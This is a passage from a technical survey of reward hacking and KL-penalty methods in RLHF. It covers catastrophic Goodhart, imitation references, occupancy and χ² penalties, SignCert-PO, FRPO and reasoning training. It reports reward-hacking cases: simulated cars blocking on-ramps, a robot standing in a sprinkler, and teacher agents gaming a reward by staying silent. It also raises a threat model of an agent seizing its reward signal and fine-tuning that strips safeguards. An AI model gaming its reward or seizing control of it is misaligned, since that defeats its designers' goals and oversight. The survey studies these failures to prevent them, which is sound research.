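With s = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the second term in the minimum is 6.4, so moving beyond 6.4 nats can't raise the limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this threshold by only 2.3 nats.

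To test how the peak gain depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √ln M. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fit about equally well.

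The experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning. The theory also doesn't explain the fall in true reward. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy can stop raising the true reward but can't lower it on average. The true reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates the answers that optimisation favours.

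### When the errors have heavy tails

Errors in the reward can also make a KL penalty ineffective even when the policy stays very close to the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They prove that if U has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If V has a light tail, these policies are also almost no better in true utility than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

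A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻² for t of at least 1. An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. Let a new policy raise this probability to 0.001 and otherwise keep the reference's proportions. The average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The divergence is

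0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

Rarer and larger errors provide the same gain for less:

| Error threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Minimum gain in proxy reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | about 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | about 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | about 1,000 | 0.00003 |

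The general proof follows the same pattern. To gain c, the new policy raises the probability that the error exceeds t to c/t. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(X>t)) nats. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

If V is independent of the error, its average doesn't change in this example. Without independence, a light tail still limits the change. If V is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.02 nats can shift its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations, by the σ√(2·KL) bound.

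No value of the penalty coefficient β prevents this. Even with β = 100, the policy in the middle row gains 1,000 with a penalty of 2, and the penalty for the policy in the last row is 0.003. The exponential-tilt formula for the best penalised policy gives no policy here, because its normalising sum Z is infinite for every β. The χ² divergence, an alternative discussed in the next section, would be about a million for the policy in the middle row.

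Kwa and colleagues also show that the argument applies to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and the right next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts. A policy can therefore put extra probability on exactly the texts with extreme reward errors.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Ziegler and colleagues used two million samples in their story tasks. In that many samples, an event with probability 10⁻¹² has a one in 500,000 chance of occurring. But errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million and would occur about twice, so training could start with those and work towards larger ones.

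Kwa and colleagues think that if designers hold the KL divergence fixed, a heavy-tailed error would probably leave true utility no better than at the start. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how large the error is when it does. Larger errors raise the proxy reward while adding little KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is high, the policy gains more proxy reward by giving up quality to make room for larger errors than by exploiting the reward less often.

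Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem without KL regularisation. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that accepts only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, much heavier than the utility's, the average utility of accepted answers returns to its original level as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every accepted answer passed through an extreme error. Best-of-n sampling would have the same problem at large n, though its ratio cap would still limit any harm.

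### When the errors have light tails

If the reward error has a light tail under the reference policy, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average error. Raising that average by 1,000 requires a KL divergence of at least about 993 nats if the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and at least 500,000 nats if it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If V and X are independent and have light tails, and V has no upper limit, the average true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. (The result presupposes that a best policy exists for each β.) The role of independence is easy to see from the weight that this policy gives each answer:

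exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

The two factors act separately, so V has the same distribution as if the designers had used an error-free reward with the same β. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, setting β = 0.5 raises the average of each by 2, so half of the proxy gain is false. The total KL divergence from the reference policy is 4 nats.

The independence condition is hard to relax. In a counterexample from the paper, true utility V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of V, so the proxy is unbiased. But a very high proxy reward is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent answer with none, so the average of V stays bounded under strong optimisation. Its limit is 1, not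 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because optimisation still favours the best of the mediocre answers.

A small change to the example makes optimisation harmful. If the large errors occur only when V is between −2 and −1, the average of V tends to −1, below the reference policy's average of 0. The errors still have light tails and average zero. A KL limit can prevent this loss if it stops the policy early enough, but the designers would need to know where to set the limit.

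### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The scores looked approximately normal for the Pythia-based model and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

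A sample of 16,000 texts could easily miss an event rarer than about one in 5,000, so it reveals little about the far tail. The researchers therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. In the heavy-tailed example, a divergence of 0.02 nats was enough for a gain of 1,000.

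These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. It also measured only the total reward, U. A light-tailed total suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, because extreme values of V and X could cancel out. Strictly, no reward model with a finite input length can have a heavy tail, because it scores a finite number of texts and so has a maximum score. In practice, a similar failure could still occur if the extreme scores are high enough to offset their rarity.

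Designers can rule out a heavy tail by bounding the reward. The change in average reward is then at most the width of the reward's range times the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of the KL divergence. But bounding the reward can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose real profits and losses have heavy tails. If designers clip its reward, the program has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

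The light tails don't explain Gao and colleagues' results, because the gold score should have kept rising if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depended on true utility, so that the answers the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

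## 2024–2026: imitators as reference policies, and replacements for the KL penalty

A limit on distance from a reference policy is only as protective as the reference. For a language model, the reference is usually a network that predicts what people write, and its predictions differ from what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make a KL limit ineffective. Other researchers accept the reference but replace the KL divergence with a stricter measure. Two proposals from 2026 keep the KL penalty and add a different kind of protection.

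### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small. A designer who trusts the person wants the new policy to have a small KL(new‖person), and a limit on KL(new‖imitator) doesn't ensure this. Suppose the person never takes a certain harmful action, while the imitator takes it with probability 0.01 and otherwise matches the person. KL(person‖imitator) is about 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

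A careful imitator can hardly avoid such errors, because in an unfamiliar situation its data don't show what the person would do. It therefore has to leave some probability on many actions the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues study this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives each n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

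Take any program that might describe the person. A second program can copy the first until some event E occurs for the first time, and from then on follow a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The second program is longer by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes or describes it. U is the training reward, v is the value the policy must exceed, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy.

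The second program therefore has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until E occurs, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. When E does occur, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight supports the reward-seeking policy. The imitator then gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, and so

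KL(reward-seeking policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2

The paper prints Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large as the proof requires. If Δ were 20 bits, the divergence would be at most 14 nats over the rest of the agent's life. The bound doesn't depend on the person's own behaviour, so it holds even if the person would never act this way.

More training data helps only by making it harder to describe an event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Time alone produces new events that are simple to describe, because "step one trillion" is a short description however much data came before it. An agent with a fixed KL budget could imitate the person until such an event and then use the whole budget at once.

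A limit on total variation would be worse than a limit on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that the best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the training reward, even if the reference is the trusted person. With a limit of 0.01, the policy could follow a disastrous plan 1% of the time, even if the person would never follow it. Any finite limit on KL divergence from the person would rule that plan out.

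Besides the theorem, the argument needs the assumption that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to obtain it is to seize control of the reward signal. It also assumes that the agent can find such a plan. The term K(v·ξ) is hard to interpret because a number can take many bits to describe, though v can be adjusted to make the product simpler.

### A teacher that says nothing

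Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy.

The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also prevented any learning. So they built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

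With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and a silent conversation has room for many such replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence, so each further empty turn added little. With 10 nats, the agents used almost the whole budget moving towards silence but could not guarantee it.

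GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the KL budget, empty turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The KL per token had halved, so a low KL per token did not indicate that the agent behaved more like the reference.

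These budgets are comparable to the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in 2019. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can change its behaviour completely within a total divergence of a size people have used. It is weaker evidence that the agent was far from any human teacher. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, which would put the agent more than 10 nats from the people in the data, but this is a guess. Language models also tend to continue any pattern that has started to repeat, which could explain why repeated silence added little divergence, without invoking Bayesian caution.

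The experiment also does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both Mixtral and the training method are too weak to show the full failure. The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build, and it proves that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it.

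### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. To select the plausible models, they rank all the models by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

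Suppose three models have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The third model drops out because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. If the other two give three actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the pessimistic imitator gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the person for help in the remaining 20% of cases.

If the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Hence

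KL(new‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new‖person)

and any KL budget is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. An action that the person would never take has probability zero under the imitator, so no policy with a finite divergence can take it. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1−δ if it is one of the hypotheses and α is less than δ times its prior weight.

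That condition is demanding, because if the shortest program describing the person has a million bits, α must be below 2^(−1,000,000), and the set may contain an enormous number of models that disagree. The requests for help do become rarer, since the sum over all time of the cube of their probability is finite. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation, and Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out an important hypothesis.

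### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take the reference policy as given and ask how good the proxy reward has to be. They measure its quality by the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

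One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in normal traffic. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck indefinitely.

Their bound on the true return uses the occupancy measure μ(s,a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Returns here include the factor 1−γ, so a policy's return is the average reward under its occupancy measure. To compare two occupancy measures, they use the χ² divergence:

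χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_ref)²/μ_ref

Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Their correlation r is then the average of PT. The part of the proxy that T doesn't explain is e = P − rT, which has mean 0 and variance 1−r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_new[e] = Σ (μ_new − μ_ref)·e ≤ √((1−r²)·χ²)

Since E_new[e] is E_new[P] − r·E_new[T], rearranging gives

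E_new[T] ≥ (1/r)·(E_new[P] − √((1−r²)·χ²))

The left side is the improvement in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations. If the right side is positive, the true return has risen, even though nobody has measured it.

The same inequality limits the proxy gain E_new[P] to √χ². With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward is therefore guaranteed to improve if the proxy gain is at least 44% of this maximum. The threshold rises to 87% for a correlation of 0.5 and 95% for 0.3. The change that reaches the maximum multiplies how often each state-action pair occurs by 1 + cP for some constant c. It raises the proxy by c and the true reward by exactly rc, whatever the errors are.

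The environment may make such a change impossible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy could improve both rewards, but the right side of the bound never rises above zero. In one version, most of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Maximizing the bound then means staying with the reference policy, which avoids reward hacking but improves neither reward.

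The correlation must also be positive. In the two-state problem with the mistaken reward of 2 for staying in j, the correlation under π_old is −0.91, so the theorem does not apply. The designers could discover this only by checking some of the rewards against what they really want.

### Why χ² and why occupancy

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the learned policy and the reference, while the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one. For a state-action pair that becomes 1,000 times as likely, the averaged quantity is 6.9 under KL and 999 under χ². The difference matters for the rare events of the previous section. A KL limit of 10 nats lets a one-in-a-million event become 76% likely, but a χ² limit of about 22,000, which guarantees a KL divergence of at most 10 nats, allows only 15%. The policies behind catastrophic Goodhart also can no longer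 achieve a large proxy gain with a small divergence, because the gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations. This bound requires the proxy's variance to be finite, which it was not in the heavy-tailed example.

Penalizing changes in occupancy instead of action probabilities accounts for small changes in behavior that add up. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also report a theorem that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the whole answer counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They would differ for a model that uses tools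 or holds a long conversation.

The occupancy ratio can't be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference's, and derive the ratio from the network's output. They then run PPO on a reward that includes the penalty. They call this method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

They tested it on traffic, insulin and three other settings. The first is a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause. The second is a chat model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The third is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method.

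| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chat model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
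| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made the larger difference in the insulin and pandemic tasks, where penalties on actions achieved almost nothing. Switching from KL to χ² mattered most in the tomato task. For the chat model, χ² led by 0.13, which is less than the spread between runs of the KL version. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states alone reached −10.24, better than every χ² version, and all of these results were far below what training on the true reward achieved.

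### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise ORPO on three grounds. Its worst-case guarantee is weak. It trains the second network too little to estimate the occupancy ratio well, so its policies still visit state-action pairs that the reference never visits. And its designers chose the penalty coefficient using the true reward, which would be unknown in practice.

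Their alternative considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and trains the policy for the worst of them. Any such reward has the form rP + √(1−r²)·W, where W also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. An adversary picks the W that hurts the policy most, which leaves a true gain of

r·E_new[P] − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − E_new[P]²)

This is the exact worst case, so it is never below the earlier bound. With r = 0.5, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.95, it guarantees a true gain of 0.20 instead of 0.17. At a proxy gain of 0.5, it limits the loss to 0.50 instead of 0.73. But both bounds become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √((1−r²)·χ²), so the new formula guarantees an improvement for the same policies as the old one. Its advantage is that it gives a tighter lower bound on the true gain.

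In the same five settings, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO's, and competitive true returns. ORPO's worst-case returns also improved when they trained its second network more thoroughly. A version of their method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features also shows which weights would hurt the policy most, but it lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features the designers had left out.

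The new method maximises worst-case return, so we should expect it to have some lead on that measure. Liu and colleagues excluded from the score any run in which the policy visited state-action pairs that the reference never visits, and reported how often this happened. A correlation measured under the reference doesn't constrain the reward for those pairs, so the excluded runs are the ones the theorem doesn't cover. The method also needs a value for r. They set it between 0.3 and 0.9 by a search on worst-case return, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Estimating the occupancy ratio also takes a lot of data, because their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples. Reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples.

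### χ² preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues had already proposed the χ² divergence for learning from preferences, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). Their method changes one function in direct preference optimisation. If z is an answer's probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the KL penalty leads to a best policy with r(y) = β ln z plus a constant. Adding half the χ² divergence to the penalty changes this to

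r(y) = β(z + ln z) + constant

χPO replaces the ln z in direct preference optimisation with z + ln z. When the ratio z is large, the reward therefore has to grow in proportion to z rather than to its logarithm. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly gives answer C a reward of 10, and the reference gives C a probability of 0.001. With β = 1, C's probability rises to 95% under the KL penalty alone, but only to 0.9% with the χ² term added. The χ² term would limit C's probability just as much if the reward of 10 were correct.

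The guarantee is that the learned policy's true reward falls short of that of any other policy π* by at most order √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref). The learner can therefore compete with any policy that the reference data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. If C is 100, a given accuracy takes about 100 times as many comparisons as it would for the reference policy itself. The theorem assumes that labellers choose according to the usual preference model, that rewards are bounded and that the policy class includes the best policy for the penalised objective. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical.

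### Distrusting the direction of an update

All these penalties treat movement away from the reference as risky, however reliable the reward model is on the answers in question. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at each sampled answer instead. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If the reward model gives an answer's advantage the wrong sign, the update moves the policy in the wrong direction.

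A reward model usually computes a list of features h for an answer and multiplies them by a list of weights w. The advantage of answer j is then w·(hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average. The smallest change in w that can reverse its sign has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ|/‖hⱼ − h̄‖

SignCert-PO assumes that the weights could be wrong by up to ε and multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, which gives its least favourable value. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the features of two answers are each a distance of 10 from the group's average. An advantage of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, but an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1, so the method discourages an answer that the reward model scored slightly above average. The designer sets ε by choosing what share of the advantages should change sign, which was 40% in one comparison.

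The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries and general instructions, using a larger model as the true judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's answer to the reference answer in the dataset. AdvPO trains against a pessimistic reward, and the behaviour-supported method, described in the previous section, restricts the policy to answers covered by the reward model's data.

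| | Before training | GRPO variant | Behaviour-supported | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
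| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The gain was large for the smallest model but small for the largest ones. On one task, the behaviour-supported method was clearly better. The researchers used the judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had little training data, and it took no longer to run than the GRPO variant.

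For the smallest model, the true reward under the GRPO variant peaked at about 100 nats from the starting policy and then fell. That peak was below SignCert-PO's final true reward, so stopping early would not have matched SignCert-PO. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave the same true reward as early stopping. SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty, however. With β = 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both methods, and SignCert-PO did better only at 0.005 and 0.01.

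Δⱼ measures how easily the reward model's judgment of an answer would change, not whether that judgment is correct. If the reward model has firmly learned to score longer answers higher, a long but empty answer can have a large Δⱼ and keep its full weight. Still, in tests on the smallest model, the reward model's judgments agreed with the true judge more often for answers with a larger Δⱼ. The formula also accounts for errors only in the final weights, not in the features, although Δⱼ predicted fairly well which signs would stay the same under random changes to the whole reward model (rank correlation 0.72).

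### Safety within a neighbourhood

Developers often fine-tune a finished model again for another purpose, and this can undo its earlier training. Fine-tuning on school mathematics, for instance, can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore put the KL limit around the model that they are training and ask how low the reward could fall anywhere inside it. They maximise

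min E_Q[r] over all Q with KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ

minus the usual KL penalty to the reference. Q stands for whatever a later developer might turn the model π into, and the limit applies on average over prompts.

The worst Q has the same exponential form as the best policy under a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed:

Q(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(−r(y)/λ)

A wider neighbourhood corresponds to a smaller λ. For a fixed λ, the robust reward becomes

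−λ ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 in 99% of its answers and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.9. The first has the higher average, but with λ = 0.2 its robust reward is 0.82, compared with 0.9 for the second. The objective penalises rare failures heavily because a small KL divergence can make a rare answer common. For large λ, the robust reward is roughly the average reward minus the variance divided by 2λ, and the best λ for a given ρ is about the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ).

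The resulting algorithm, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), modifies GRPO without adding computation. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models with either FRPO or GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models kept refusing harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. Learning less from the fine-tuning does not explain the difference, since after the mathematics training the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the problems and the GRPO version solved 55.5%.

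In a second experiment, the researchers protected a skill instead of safe behaviour. They trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples.

| | GRPO | FRPO, λ = 10 | FRPO, λ = 2 | FRPO, λ = 0.5 | FRPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics before fine-tuning | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics after fine-tuning | 42.3% | 44.5% | 64.5% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
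| Programming after fine-tuning | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

With λ = 2, the model kept 22 percentage points more of its mathematical accuracy and learned to program equally well. The best λ in the safety experiments was 0.2. The rewards in the mathematics task varied about ten times as much, so the formula correctly predicted a λ ten times as large.

The theory is less exact than this agreement suggests. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically moves a model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and used these figures for ρ. But ρ in the derivation limits the divergence over a whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats, which would give a λ of about 0.009 for the safety task instead of 0.09. The experiments show that FRPO reduces the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but with λ = 0.2 the derivation covers only much smaller divergences.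 The derivation also gives no guarantee against someone who fine-tunes the model beyond that range to remove its safeguards.

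## 2025–2026: reasoning training weakens or drops the fixed reference

For language models, the KL penalty mostly protects against errors in a learned reward. In 2025, developers published methods for training models to reason at length about problems whose answers a program can check. Some of these methods used a much weaker penalty or changed its reference policy during training, and others removed the penalty.

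### Answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without human demonstrations. They rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. A program checked its mathematics answers against known results and ran its code on test cases. They did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

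An answer that passes such a check is usually correct, so a KL penalty has less reward error to guard against. But the check covers only part of what people want. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. Jaques and colleagues had instead relied on a reference model to preserve qualities that their reward left out.

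DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests, which no program can grade. It applied them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Long answers are a second reason to weaken the penalty. In the PPO method of the earlier projects, the penalty is part of the reward and adds up over the answer. With β = 0.02 and a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 0.02 for an answer of 100 tokens but 2 for one of 10,000. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the long answer's total reward is negative even when it is correct. DeepSeek's researchers note that this may stop answers from growing longer.

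They used GRPO, which puts an estimate of the divergence directly into the loss. When training applies the estimate token by token, an early token does not pay for the divergence of later ones. If the current policy gives a sampled token probability p and the reference gives it q, the estimate is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

Over tokens drawn from the current policy, q/p averages to 1, so the estimate averages to KL(π‖π_ref). Training treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so the gradient of the estimate is (1 − q/p)∇ln p, which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). The update therefore reduces the divergence in the opposite direction from the one logged. Reducing KL(π_ref‖π) mainly discourages the model from dropping tokens that the reference uses.

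### A reference that moves

DeepSeek set β to 0.001, while the best values for InstructGPT were about 0.01 to 0.02. With β at 0.001, the ordinary KL-penalised objective would allow a divergence of up to 1,000 nats for a gain of 1 in average reward.

The researchers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. They did this to balance exploration against training stability, since the policy can move far from the initial model over thousands of steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it had 26 successive references.

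A reset turns a limit on the whole journey into a limit on each stage. Suppose every stage reaches the best policy under the penalty. The first stage multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second does the same to the result, and after k stages the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

This is the best policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/k, so twenty-six stages at 0.001 would be equivalent to one long stage at about 0.00004.

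Suppose the first reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. With β = 0.1, the first stage raises the success rate to 2.2%, and more training would not raise it further. If the designers then reset the reference, a second stage raises the rate to 99.8%. The policy moves 0.2 nats from its reference in the first stage and 3.8 nats in the second, but it ends 13.8 nats from the first reference. The calculation is the same if the rare answer is a wrong one that the checking program accepts.

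DeepSeek's stages may have ended well short of these optima. Each lasted only 25 rounds of fresh samples, so the number of steps probably also limited how far the policy moved.

### Removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the KL term. The researchers argue that this restriction "is not necessary" because a model learning long reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model. Their basic reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known result and −1 if it does not. They keep PPO's clipping relative to the policy that sampled the answers.

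DAPO, which drops the KL penalty, raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, from near zero to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps. These results show that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that the penalty held DeepSeek back. The researchers attribute the improvement over ordinary GRPO, from 30% to 50%, to five other changes.

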